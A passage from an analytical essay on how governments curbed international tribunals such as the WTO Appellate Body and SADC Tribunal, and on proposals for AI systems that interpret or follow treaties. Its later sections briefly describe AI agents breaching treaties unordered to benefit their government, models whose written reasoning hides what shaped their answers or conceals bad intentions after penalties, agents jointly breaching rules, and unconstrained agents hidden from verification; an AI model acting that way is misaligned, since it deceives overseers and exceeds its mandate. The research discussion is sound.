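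This last statement is partly fair. The United States wants an interpreter that cannot build up a body of law, while most sponsors of the appointments proposal want two levels of binding review. Deadlines and word limits do not resolve that disagreement. But other governments have become more open to change. The United Kingdom told the DSB in May 2026 that a fully functioning system would not mean a return to the way things were, and the 2024 draft would have allowed much narrower appeals than the DSU does. A government that wanted a weaker appeals tribunal, rather than none, therefore had something to negotiate over.

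Ministers spent a day on WTO reform at their March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, but, according to Trade β Blog, produced no meaningful outcome. In May the new DSB chairman, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, proposed resuming the talks on dispute settlement. The EU wants a working system but was reluctant. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) shows that the EU thought conditions were not yet right for negotiation, and that it would accept the chairman's plan for information sessions only if they remained "purely informational".

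Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports that at the first session, on 25 September, members agreed they needed to relearn the history of the system, the ways of resolving disputes, and their own discussions since 2022. In October the United States objected even to the chairman summarising members' positions.

The second session, on 27 October, covered alternatives to litigation and the possibility of making panel reports final. If the DSB could adopt a panel report despite an appeal, or if members gave up appeals, no one could block a report by appealing into the void. This should suit the United States, which accepts panels without an appeals tribunal under its agreement with Canada and Mexico. It would also keep any standing body from accumulating authority over the agreements.

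Making panel reports final is less attractive to the United States as a defendant, because it could no longer stop an adverse report. USTR blames panels as well as the Appellate Body for adding to or reducing members' rights, and METI notes that it repeated this charge in March 2025. The EU would give up the review that it says panels need, and nobody could reconcile panels that read the same clause differently. A better chance to comment on a panel's draft, as the 2024 text proposed, would catch some errors, but the panel would still be judging its own mistakes.

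The WTO reports that the third session followed the DSB meeting of 24 November and dealt with developing countries' access to the system. Trade β Blog has found members' positions converging only on this subject, and differences remain there too.

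## Other tribunals that states suspended, corrected or restrained

Governments have acted against other international courts, usually with less success than the United States had at the WTO. Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, found that most supposed cases of backlash amount to angry speeches or proposals that nobody seriously pursues, and that when states revise the treaties behind international courts, they nearly always give the courts more power. They distinguish ordinary resistance, such as criticism or slow compliance, from campaigns to destroy a court or radically cut its powers. Other scholars call ordinary resistance pushback and reserve the term backlash for these campaigns.

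### How Zimbabwe emptied a tribunal

The governments of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc that then had 15 members, modelled their tribunal on the European Court of Justice, partly to satisfy European donors. They let private individuals sue states before it. In 2007 Michael Campbell, a white farmer in Zimbabwe, brought the tribunal its first major case. President Robert Mugabe's government meant to seize his farm under its land redistribution programme, and 77 other white farmers joined the suit.

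Zimbabwe argued that the tribunal could not hear human rights claims. The SADC treaty mentions human rights only in general clauses, and Zimbabwe said members would have to adopt a separate protocol before judges could apply them. The tribunal rejected this argument in a few lines. In November 2008 it ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to compensate them fairly. One judge dissented on discrimination, reasoning that whites owned most of the large farms and any land redistribution would fall mainly on them. Alter and colleagues think the judges could reasonably have declined jurisdiction, and that a ruling confined to access to the courts would have been a mostly symbolic victory for the farmers.

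Mugabe called the judgment "absolute nonsense". The tribunal found Zimbabwe in contempt in June 2009 and July 2010, and reported it to the SADC Summit, the meeting of members' heads of state. Zimbabwe's justice minister replied that the tribunal had never legally existed, because two-thirds of the members had not ratified its protocol. Lorand Bartels, a Cambridge law professor who reviewed the question for SADC, rejected that claim.

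Zimbabwe stopped the tribunal from accepting new complaints without having to win the legal argument. In August 2010 the terms of five judges were about to expire, and every member had to consent to renew them. Mugabe refused, which left four judges, too few to accept new complaints. The tribunal's protocol required members to fill vacancies within three months but, like the DSU, had no fallback if they did not. Officially, the Summit had only ordered a review of the tribunal's role. In May 2011 it announced a moratorium on all cases and again appointed no judges.

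The members' justice ministers and attorneys general recommended reappointing the judges, and in 2012 they approved a compromise that would have kept the right of individuals to sue, added an appeals chamber and postponed human rights cases until the members agreed on a further legal instrument. The compromise addressed Zimbabwe's objection about jurisdiction but kept the Campbell rulings in force, and Mugabe rejected it. In August 2014 the Summit adopted a new protocol that limits the tribunal to disputes between states.

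A consensus rule normally protects a court, because one friendly government can veto any change to its mandate. But once the SADC Tribunal had lost its judges, the same rule meant that the other governments needed Zimbabwe's agreement to restore it. The United States has had a similar veto over restoring the WTO Appellate Body since December 2019. Zimbabwe did not need economic power to block the tribunal's return, since its economy was in ruins, although Mugabe's standing as a liberation leader made other presidents reluctant to confront him.

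Zimbabwe never persuaded the other members to annul the rulings, and Campbell's lawyers obtained a payment of about $20,000 through the South African courts. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *South Africa’s role in the denial of justice in southern Africa* recounts that opponents also challenged the South African president's role in the suspension and the new protocol. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in December 2018 that he had acted unconstitutionally.

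### Two African courts that survived

Gambia tried something similar in West Africa. In June 2008 the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ordered Gambia to free a detained journalist, Ebrima Manneh, and pay him $100,000. The next year Gambia proposed six changes to the court, including an appeals procedure and a rule that complainants must first try their national courts. Officials in the ECOWAS secretariat told human rights groups about the proposals early enough for the groups to organise against them. A committee of legal experts advised the member states to reject the changes, and the justice ministers agreed.

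Kenya partly succeeded in restraining the East African Court of Justice. In November 2006 the court provisionally barred Kenya's nominees from the regional assembly because the government had divided the seats among political parties instead of holding an election. Kenya tried to have the court abolished, but Uganda and Tanzania, then the only other member states, refused, and Kenya also failed to force out the court's two Kenyan judges. However, 17 days after the ruling, the three presidents endorsed treaty amendments that created an appeals division, set a two-month deadline for private complaints and added grounds for removing judges. Kenya eventually obeyed the ruling and held new elections.

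Alter and colleagues, who interviewed more than 50 people, attribute the different results mainly to procedure. Where officials followed the rules on consultation, lawyers and campaigners had time to defend the court. Kenya moved too quickly for them, and several interviewees said SADC officials helped Zimbabwe misreport what the Summit had decided.

This explanation does not carry over well to the WTO, where years of open debate have not ended the blockade. The rules on expired terms probably matter more there. An ECOWAS judge stays in office until a successor arrives, and the court kept working through a delay of several years in appointing judges. The Appellate Body's Rule 15 let former members finish old appeals but not take new ones. Alter and colleagues doubt that better appointment rules would have saved the SADC tribunal from such an inflammatory case, and they may be right. But with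 better rules, Zimbabwe would have had to persuade other governments to act, which its legal argument had not done.

The African cases also give little support to the idea that states punish courts in proportion to their overreach. Gambia attacked a court that was acting clearly within an explicit human rights mandate. The East African treaty postpones human rights jurisdiction until the members adopt a protocol, which they have not done. The East African court has heard human rights complaints anyway since 2007, by treating them as breaches of the treaty's fundamental principles, and it still does so despite repeated objections from governments.

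### How three governments overruled their arbitrators

The *North American Free Trade Agreement* (NAFTA), which Canada, Mexico and the United States applied from 1994 to 2020, let investors from one country sue the government of another before arbitrators chosen for the case. Article 1105 required governments to treat these investors in accordance with international law, including "fair and equitable treatment" and "full protection and security".

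Arbitrators soon gave these words a wide meaning. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), a majority thought that Canada's breach of the duty not to discriminate against foreign investors also established a breach of Article 1105. In *Pope & Talbot v. Canada*, an American lumber company complained about how Canada ran its export quotas. The tribunal held in April 2001 that the duty of fairness went beyond what international law required. Under this reading, an investor could win by proving unfair treatment, without showing that the government had fallen below the international minimum.

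The three trade ministers answered on 31 July 2001, sitting as the Free Trade Commission that oversaw the agreement. In the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001), they declared that Article 1105 guarantees only the minimum standard of treatment of foreigners under customary international law, the law that arises from the general practice of states. They said that the two disputed phrases require nothing beyond that standard, and that a breach of another provision does not establish a breach of Article 1105. They also declared that NAFTA imposed no general duty of confidentiality on the parties to these cases, and promised to publish the documents. Under Article 1131(2) of NAFTA, the commission's interpretations bound the arbitrators. The commission decided by consensus, so all three governments had to agree.

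Canada had already lost on the merits in *Pope & Talbot*, but the tribunal had not yet set damages. In September the Government of Canada presented the new interpretation to the tribunal in *Canada's Submission re Implications of the Interpretation of NAFTA Article 1105* (2001). The arbitrators were irritated, and in May 2002 they wrote that, if they had to choose, they would call it an amendment rather than an interpretation. They still applied it, found that Canada's conduct had fallen below even the minimum standard, and awarded the company less than half a million dollars.

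Later tribunals were more willing to accept the interpretation. In *Mondev v. United States* (2002) and *ADF v. United States* (2003), the tribunals treated it as binding and the investors lost. But they also held that customary law had developed since a well-known ruling in the 1920s had required outrageous conduct by the state to find a breach. Lawyers' arguments shifted from whether fairness was an extra duty to how much fairness custom now required. The ministers had ruled out one reading of Article 1105, but the standard they replaced it with was also vague. The tribunal in *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009) set a very high bar for investors, while the tribunal in *Merrill & Ring v. Canada* (2010) set a lower one.

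The small number of parties made agreement easier, but their interests mattered more. An expansive reading of Article 1105 benefited companies, which had no vote in the commission. All three governments had recently been defendants and expected to be again, so each gained from a narrower rule. In a WTO dispute, the winner is another government, which can withhold its consent to any correction. Canada and the United States would probably not have agreed on an interpretation about zeroing, even with no other governments involved, because Canadian lumber companies were paying the duties.

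The same fact explains the weakness of the NAFTA method. Canada helped change the law during a case it was losing, and investors had no say. States can also use a power to interpret a treaty to amend it without ratification, which Article IX:2 of the WTO agreement forbids.

### European pressure on the human rights court

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals against members of the Council of Europe, which had 47 members during this dispute. It treats the European Convention on Human Rights as a "living instrument" whose meaning develops with European society. Its rulings on prisoners' voting rights and asylum angered several governments, and British Conservatives discussed leaving the Convention.

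The critics concentrated on two principles the Court already used. Subsidiarity means that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights and the Court steps in only when they fail. The margin of appreciation is the latitude the Court leaves to those authorities, for example when they decide whether a limit on privacy is necessary. The Court decides how wide the margin is and usually narrows it as more European states abandon a restriction.

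Britain hosted a conference on reforming the European Court of Human Rights in Brighton in April 2012. Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas, in *The Failure to Destroy the Authority of the European Court*, report that the final declaration was much milder than the British draft. It praised the Court's work and confirmed that its judgments bind governments, but encouraged it to give more prominence to subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation. Protocol 15, which took effect in 2021 after every member had ratified it, added both principles to the Convention's preamble, which now gives states a margin of appreciation "subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the Court. According to the official explanatory report, this was meant to be consistent with the Court's existing case law. Denmark pressed for more deference to states at a conference in Copenhagen in 2018, but the declaration adopted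 there left the final decision on any violation with the Court.

Britain could not have blocked appointments to the European Court of Human Rights as the United States did at the WTO. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elects the judges by majority vote for a single nine-year term, and they stay until their successors arrive, so no government can block a reappointment or leave seats vacant. Overriding a judgment requires the agreement of every member state, and the members have never overridden one.

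### Whether the Strasbourg court became more deferential

*Rebalancing European Human Rights* (Madsen 2018) found that after Brighton the Court referred to the margin of appreciation more often, especially in cases about privacy and about which complaints it may hear. But a court can mention the margin and still rule against the government. *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (Stiansen and Voeten 2020) studied the Court's rulings instead, and found that it issued fewer judgments against established democracies that had criticised it at the reform conferences.

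For *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, Helfer and Voeten (2022) read the separate opinions in nearly 400 judgments of the Grand Chamber, the 17 judges who hear the most important cases. They counted how often at least one judge accused the majority of abandoning earlier rulings or settled doctrine in the government's favour. This happened in 24% of judgments from 1999 to 2005 and in 40% from 2012 to 2018. Helfer and Voeten concede that dissenting judges may exaggerate, and that the majority may sincerely believe it is only clarifying the law.

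Stone Sweet and colleagues reject this conclusion. They reread 23 of the judgments from 2012 to 2017, choosing those most likely to show a retreat, and found only one that did. This was *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), in which the Court upheld a French ban on covering the face in public, and one of the three authors did not consider even this ruling a retreat.

Careful readers disagree about whether *Animal Defenders v. United Kingdom* (2013) was a retreat by the European Court of Human Rights. By nine votes to eight, the Grand Chamber upheld a British ban on political advertising on television and radio, which had stopped a campaign against the use of primates for entertainment. The Court had ruled against Switzerland over a similar ban in 2001, and five of the dissenting judges suggested that the majority had in effect overruled that decision. The majority gave weight to how carefully Parliament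 and the British courts had examined the ban. Stone Sweet and colleagues do not count the ruling as a retreat, because the Court had ruled in Ireland's favour in a 2003 case and the Grand Chamber had to choose between the two earlier decisions.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. A court can keep all its precedents and still rule for governments more often, by accepting the balance that national courts have struck. Rereading 23 judgments for broken precedents would not reveal this shift. The fall in adverse judgments could reflect it, but could also mean that national courts had become better at applying the Convention. On balance, the Court probably did become somewhat more deferential, mainly towards established democracies. *International Courts and the Use of Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, which covers rulings on torture and ill-treatment from 1967 to 2023,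 partly supports this. An article from Columbia University's school of public affairs (SIPA) reports a similar retreat on the rights of refugees and asylum seekers.

Deference may not win over the public. Voeten's *The ECtHR's Coping Strategy* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes survey experiments in Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom that varied who won an imaginary case and whether the European court disagreed with the national one. People cared about who won, and hardly at all about whether the European court had deferred. Deference has not ended governments' complaints either. In May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, including Italy and Denmark, published a letter accusing the European court of limiting their power to expel foreign criminals.

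### Comparing the control points

| Tribunal | Trigger | Control point | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body | Rulings on trade remedies and complaints about its conduct | Appointments | One objection | No appeals heard since December 2019 |
| SADC Tribunal | Ruling on Zimbabwe's land seizures | Renewal of judges, then a new protocol | One refusal to block renewals; consensus in principle for the protocol | No new cases after 2010; the new protocol excludes individuals |
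| East African Court of Justice | Ruling on Kenya's assembly seats | Treaty amendment | All three members | Survived, with tighter limits |
| ECOWAS Court | Ruling on a detained Gambian journalist | Proposed amendment | Consensus | Proposal failed |
| NAFTA tribunals | Wide reading of "fair and equitable treatment" | Binding joint interpretation | All three members | Arbitrators applied it but disagreed about custom |
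| European Court of Human Rights | Rulings on prisoners' votes and asylum | Declarations and a new preamble | Ratification by all members for the preamble | Powers intact; probably more deference |

The WTO and SADC tribunals are the only two in the table that stopped working, and the only two that a single government could stop by withholding consent. Support from other members made less difference. Several southern African governments seem to have opposed Zimbabwe at first, and most WTO members still oppose the United States.

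A veto over appointments does not necessarily disable a court, however. All EU governments must agree on the judges of the European Court of Justice, and none has used its veto to leave the court without judges. A refusal would achieve little, since its judges also stay until their successors take over.

These six cases cannot show how often backlash succeeds. The WTO and SADC tribunals are famous because they collapsed, and a list that begins with them makes international courts look more fragile than they are. Alter and colleagues chose their three African courts because each had faced a credible threat, so the closure of one of the three does not give a general rate either. Estimating that rate would require counting all international courts, including the many that no government has tried to close.

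Counting the courts that survived also introduces bias. Some are safe because governments rarely use them, or because their judges avoid rulings that would provoke a powerful member. If the European evidence is right, judges sometimes give way before any government acts, and a list of attacks on courts would miss those cases.

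## Proposals for AI systems that interpret treaties, and how models perform

Every tribunal governments have curbed so far had human judges, and proposals for AI systems that interpret treaties generally keep human judges in charge. These proposals are easy to confuse because an AI system could do three quite different jobs.

An AI adviser helps a person decide what a treaty means, for example by finding earlier rulings or drafting an argument. A treaty-following agent acts for a government and reads a treaty to avoid breaking it. An AI interpreter would settle the treaty's meaning for all the parties, with no further appeal, as the Appellate Body did.

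| Role | Whose conduct its reading controls | Who can correct it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nobody's, until a person adopts the reading | The person it advises | In use |
| Treaty-following agent | Its own | Its government, or a tribunal the treaty names | Proposed |
| AI interpreter | Every party's | Nobody, unless the parties override it | Hypothetical |

### Who would have the last word

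*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi 2025) proposes AI agents that follow treaties, with independent human experts keeping the final say over what a treaty means. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026) reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025. They discussed AI agents that refuse to break the law, and that might judge whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would decide. Courts would keep their authority under that method, but it would not work for an AI interpreter, which would have no higher court whose decisions it could predict.

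*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) comes closest to handing decisions over to AI. Caputo expects that AI systems will probably one day design better institutions for governing AI than people do, but would reserve some subjects for people and suggests that an accountable human should still approve important decisions. The paper does not deal with treaties, and none of these works proposes giving an AI system final authority over an international agreement.

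Commercial arbitration has gone further than diplomacy in using AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that administers disputes, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction cases that the parties argue on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. The system is formally an adviser, but if reviewers signed nearly every draft unchanged, it would in practice be deciding the cases. The stakes are much smaller than in a treaty dispute, since the parties opt in and the award settles only their own contract.

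### Why governments might want treaty-following agents

A government might use AI agents that care only about its interests for logistics, intelligence or trade administration. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that doing so would help the government. Other governments could not easily tell whether an official had ordered the breach, and might assume that one had. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that these agents, which they call henchmen, would have much less reason to do any of this. Even a government that meant to keep its promises would then have trouble convincing others that it would.

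Their solution is to build agents that generally obey their government but refuse to breach a designated treaty, which they call an AI-guiding treaty. Two governments could then trust each other's agents without inspecting everything the agents did. The agents would not be parties to the treaty or have legal duties under it, but its text would limit their actions roughly as an AI company's written principles limit its models.

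Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer to keep the government responsible by treating an agent's acts as acts of the state under the existing law of state responsibility, without making the agent a legal person. They also want the treaty to name the agents it covers. Otherwise an agent might reason that the treaty does not apply to it because treaties bind states and it is not a state.

### How an agent would choose a reading

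The proposal concentrates on future treaties about AI, but Maas and Olasunkanmi think it could extend to others, including trade agreements. The zeroing dispute shows how it might work. Imagine that the US Department of Commerce had an agent that calculated dumping margins and followed the Anti-Dumping Agreement, and that an official told it to zero in an annual review. The agent would reason roughly as follows:

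1. It notices that the instruction may conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision, here Article 9.3, and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal the treaty designates, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares the estimate with a level of "acceptable legal risk" that the treaty or the tribunal may have set.
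5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and otherwise goes ahead.

The outcome would depend heavily on the third step. An agent that treated the Appellate Body's rulings as authoritative would refuse to zero. An agent that treated them as binding only on the parties to each case, which was the American position, might find the risk acceptable. Unless governments settled their argument about precedent before they built the agents, each would build its own answer into its agent.

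A full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could reserve it for doubtful cases, as people consult lawyers only when unsure, or could reuse the stored reasoning of other agents that had faced similar situations. Reuse would save computing power, but it would create a kind of precedent that no government had reviewed.

The agents could apply the usual rules in the Vienna Convention, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so Maas and Olasunkanmi see no bar to an AI system doing it. They do see practical problems. Some negotiating records are scattered or closed to outsiders. Interpreters must also consider how governments have applied the treaty since signing it, and a government could flood the internet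 with false evidence of that practice. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time.

Alternatively, governments could write special rules of interpretation into the treaty. They could define technical terms, list the records that count as evidence, and draft a much longer text than usual, since AI agents can search long documents quickly. This would remove some accidental gaps but do less for deliberate ones, and the missing definition of "public body" was probably deliberate. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that governments may be able to agree only on superficial ideas, and that a longer treaty may contain more ambiguities.

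### The best reading and a defensible one

Even with special rules, some provisions would have two or more defensible readings. A neutral judge would look for the best reading, while a government's lawyer would look for a defensible one that favours the client. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that governments would deploy agents that ignored their interests when choosing between such readings. The two sides' agents might then follow the same treaty in different ways, and the governments would have to tolerate small differences.

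If an American agent zeroed and a Korean agent did not, each could have a respectable legal argument, and Korean exporters would pay the difference, so disagreements between agents might not be minor. Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement was supposed to solve this problem for human officials.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes sending these disputes to a specialised human tribunal whose rulings all the agents would have to follow. The tribunal could rule after an incident, and could also decide hypothetical cases in advance to give the agents more guidance. Over time, the agents could use its case law to work out answers to new questions. Hypothetical rulings make sense for agents that must act within seconds, but they are advisory opinions, which the United States considered an abuse when the Appellate Body gave them.

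*Treaty-Following AI* cites the fight over the Appellate Body as a warning about poorly designed treaties. A tribunal could also move so far from what governments intended that they would leave the treaty. The paper responds that a tribunal able to change its mind would at least keep the AI agents from being permanently tied to one text.

It is less clear how much the tribunal would control in practice. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine each agent making tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. No tribunal could review more than a tiny fraction of them, so most of the agents' readings would stand unless another government noticed the result and complained. They also suggest that the treaty could direct agents to follow the practice of other agents, which would keep their readings consistent and make it harder to mislead them with false evidence. It would also let the agents' practice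 shape the treaty's meaning. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that counting this practice as evidence of what governments think the law is would be contentious.

### What stands in the way

Maas and Olasunkanmi say that current agents are too brittle and unreliable for their scheme, which they designed for more capable future agents. They also acknowledge several problems that better legal reasoning would not solve.

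One problem is verification, because a government has to know that the other side's agents follow the treaty and will still follow it after the next update. The other side could also run unconstrained agents in a hidden data centre, or let a private company run them. Possible checks include monitoring data centres' energy use, confirming that nobody has altered an approved model, and having a certified third-party agent audit samples of the agents' legal judgements. All of these would need further work, and some would bring back the intrusive inspection that the scheme was meant to reduce.

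A team of agents might together breach a treaty even though each agent's own actions were lawful, and each might conclude that another agent was responsible. More capable agents could also be harder to supervise, because an agent good enough at legal argument might justify a bad reading of the treaty so well that human lawyers could not find the flaw.

The workshop scholars worried about the opposite problem, that agents might follow the law too strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research on automatic enforcement of European data protection law, which could give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. The same could happen in trade law, because governments have litigated only some of the breaches they could complain about. The participants also asked whether a law-following agent should interpret a law by its wording or its purpose, and said its designers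 have to make this choice explicitly.

### Lessons from delegating to expert agencies

Caputo draws on American administrative law, which governs what powers Congress may delegate to expert agencies and how courts check them. Agencies know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and may drift from the purpose they were given. An AI system would present the same two problems.

Caputo would apply requirements to AI systems similar to those that govern agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle", and must be especially explicit on questions of major importance. Courts can require an agency to consider the whole record and give its real reasons rather than ones invented afterwards, even when the judges cannot assess the technical answer. Agencies must also notify the people a rule affects and consider their comments. Caputo might keep some decisions, such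 as thresholds for critical risks or the military use of autonomous AI, in human hands or under close human supervision.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the deference to agencies' readings of statutes that had once protected zeroing in American courts. Caputo explains the decision as a judgement that this deference gave agencies too much freedom and too little oversight in interpreting the laws that gave them their powers. The same reasoning bears on the charge that the Appellate Body overreached, since it had the last word on the limits of its own mandate when it interpreted the DSU's deadlines and its own Rule 15. By that reasoning, an AI system should not have the last word on the limits of its mandate either.

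The analogy is weaker for correcting interpretations, because Congress can rewrite a statute far more easily than the WTO's members can override a ruling. Requirements to give reasons and invite comments work best when somebody can act on what they reveal. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit every AI governance problem.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

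Giving reasons is a useful check only if the reasons are true. In experiments published in 2025, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law, which depends on what states do and accept as law. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. But when the scholars asked how the models had reached those answers, it turned out that they had not followed that method and had in effect searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit organisations, instead of looking for evidence from governments.

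Other research suggests that the problem is widespread. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Training that rewards answers people like can make a model agree with its user, or make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. When researchers penalised models for showing bad intentions in their written reasoning, some models learned to hide those intentions. An agent biased towards its own government's view might therefore produce a well-argued opinion that concealed the bias.

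Maas and Olasunkanmi describe two possible responses. Governments could require agents that can be shown to reason by the accepted methods, which nobody can yet guarantee. Or they could test the agents on many cases until both sides accepted the answers, regardless of how the agents reached them. People already evaluate human judges partly by their consistency and resistance to improper influence. But we have some reason to think that a human judge understands legal concepts much as the drafters did, and less reason to think that an AI system does.

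Testing might be enough for an agent whose conduct a tribunal can later condemn. It is a weaker basis for relying on an AI interpreter, because a losing government would want to know why it lost, and later cases would depend on the reasoning as well as the result.

### How well models do legal work

Models have improved quickly at legal tasks with a recognised standard. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. GPT-5, released that August, scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks.

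Results on international law are more mixed. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary case before the International Court of Justice. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that the submissions received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the substantive analysis weaker. In a simulated appeal from a war crimes conviction, earlier rulings strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. This matched the behaviour of law students but not of professional judges.

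These tests show that a model can write a good brief, which is most of what an adviser needs, but an interpreter has to choose between good briefs for opposing sides. O'Keefe and colleagues add that judging the quality of briefs and memos is inherently subjective, and that the published judgments models learn from often leave out part of the reasoning. GPT-4o's tendency to follow earlier rulings would please governments that want consistency but worry a government that thought the earlier ruling was wrong.

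### Five models reading the same rules

Models also disagree with one another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement among five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models, such as a rule that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment".

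They measure disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the models finds that a response complies and the rest find that it does not, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when one dissents, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of them. These rates exaggerate how often each model dissents, because a conversation counts even if only one does. If each of the five models independently departed from a common answer 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half the conversations. To reach 85%, each would have to depart about a third of the time, which would be a serious problem in a court.

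He and colleagues then gave all the models instructions for interpreting the rules, using 12 modelled on the principles that American judges use to read statutes. One was to read narrowly, for the text, and another was to read broadly, for the purpose. The researchers tested them on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest without any instruction, so the guidance generally helped, but how much depended on the rule. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

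Without instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, though not for every rule. If models read treaties broadly too, they would tend to extend governments' obligations, which is what the United States accused the Appellate Body of doing. Governments could instruct a model to read narrowly, but they would first have to agree on the instruction.

Rewriting the rules worked better than instructing the interpreters. In a second experiment, a small model revised five other rules to reduce disagreement among a larger model's judgments under the 12 approaches. Average entropy for a rule about minimising threats to humanity fell from 0.41 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. However, a rule requiring responses to "discourage and oppose" torture became one forbidding them to "promote or condone" it. A neutral description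 of torture might break the original rule but would satisfy the revised one. In a treaty, this change would reduce the parties' obligations, which the DSU forbids adjudicators to do.

He and colleagues concede that agreement between interpreters does not show that they have understood what the rule's author meant. They also tested rules for chatbots rather than laws, on models that newer ones have surpassed, so their percentages do not predict how often current systems would disagree about a treaty. Their finding that the instruction can change the answer is more likely to carry over, because human judges who favour the text also disagree with those who favour the purpose.

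Language could be another source of disagreement. The WTO agreements are equally authentic in English, French and Spanish, and an agent might reach different answers depending on which version it read. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that an agent could also compare the versions to clear up a doubtful phrase, and they leave open which effect would be larger.

### Whether a model can be blind to the parties

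A government that lost before an AI interpreter would want to know whether the system had favoured its opponent. A test on WTO documents suggests that hiding the countries' names from the system would not be an effective safeguard.

*TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) collects the records of 1,170 trade concerns from 1995 to 2026. These are complaints that one member raises about another's measures in WTO committees, usually without litigation. In one, China objected from April 2023 to Türkiye's tariffs on electric vehicles, which later became the subject of dispute DS629. The researchers replaced the names of all countries, their peoples and their national agencies with placeholders, then asked six models which member was defending its measure.

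The models, which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, correctly identified the defendant in 81% to 93% of the concerns. Always guessing the European Union, the most frequent defendant, would have been right for 19%. Hiding every name instead of only the defendant's made almost no difference. The models probably recognised many defendants from the products and policies involved, and some of the records may have been in their training data, because the WTO publishes them.

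A model that recognises a country does not necessarily favour it, and human judges also know who the parties are. More worryingly, all six models identified Western members much more accurately than others. If this reflects better knowledge of Western governments' policies, a model might also understand their legal arguments better, but Banerjee and Dasgupta did not test that. When they asked the models to write the defending government's final statement, the models produced fluent, suitably diplomatic text that had little in common with the government's actual statement.

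The study did not ask the models to interpret a treaty. A more direct test of bias would give a model the same treaty question twice, with the complainant and the defendant swapped, and check whether the answer changed. The zeroing cases would suit this test because several governments challenged the same American practice.

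## What the Appellate Body episode predicts for an AI interpreter

Writers on AI governance still hold up the WTO as a model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests that the WTO's binding dispute settlement offers insights for designing "transparent, impartial, and enforceable" procedures for disputes over AI. The blockade is as instructive as the original design, but its lessons for an AI interpreter have to be inferred, because no state has set one up.

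Six predictions follow from the record. Each has a rough probability of coming true within about ten years if several states, including a major power, gave an AI system final authority over a treaty with burdensome obligations. The probabilities are judgements, because one well-documented collapse and a handful of comparable courts are too few cases to calculate from. Most courts survive attacks, and Pollack (2022) notes in *International court curbing in Geneva* that studies of backlash had generally been optimistic for that reason. He draws his lessons from the American success against the Appellate Body.

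### A treaty with one undefined phrase

Suppose ten states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) in a training run for an AI model, but they don't define "training run". They approve a particular AI model to interpret the agreement for four years and make its rulings final.

A company in State A trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ to improve it by rewarding good answers. State B complains. Both stages are under the cap if they are separate training runs, but if they are one run, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is 20% over.

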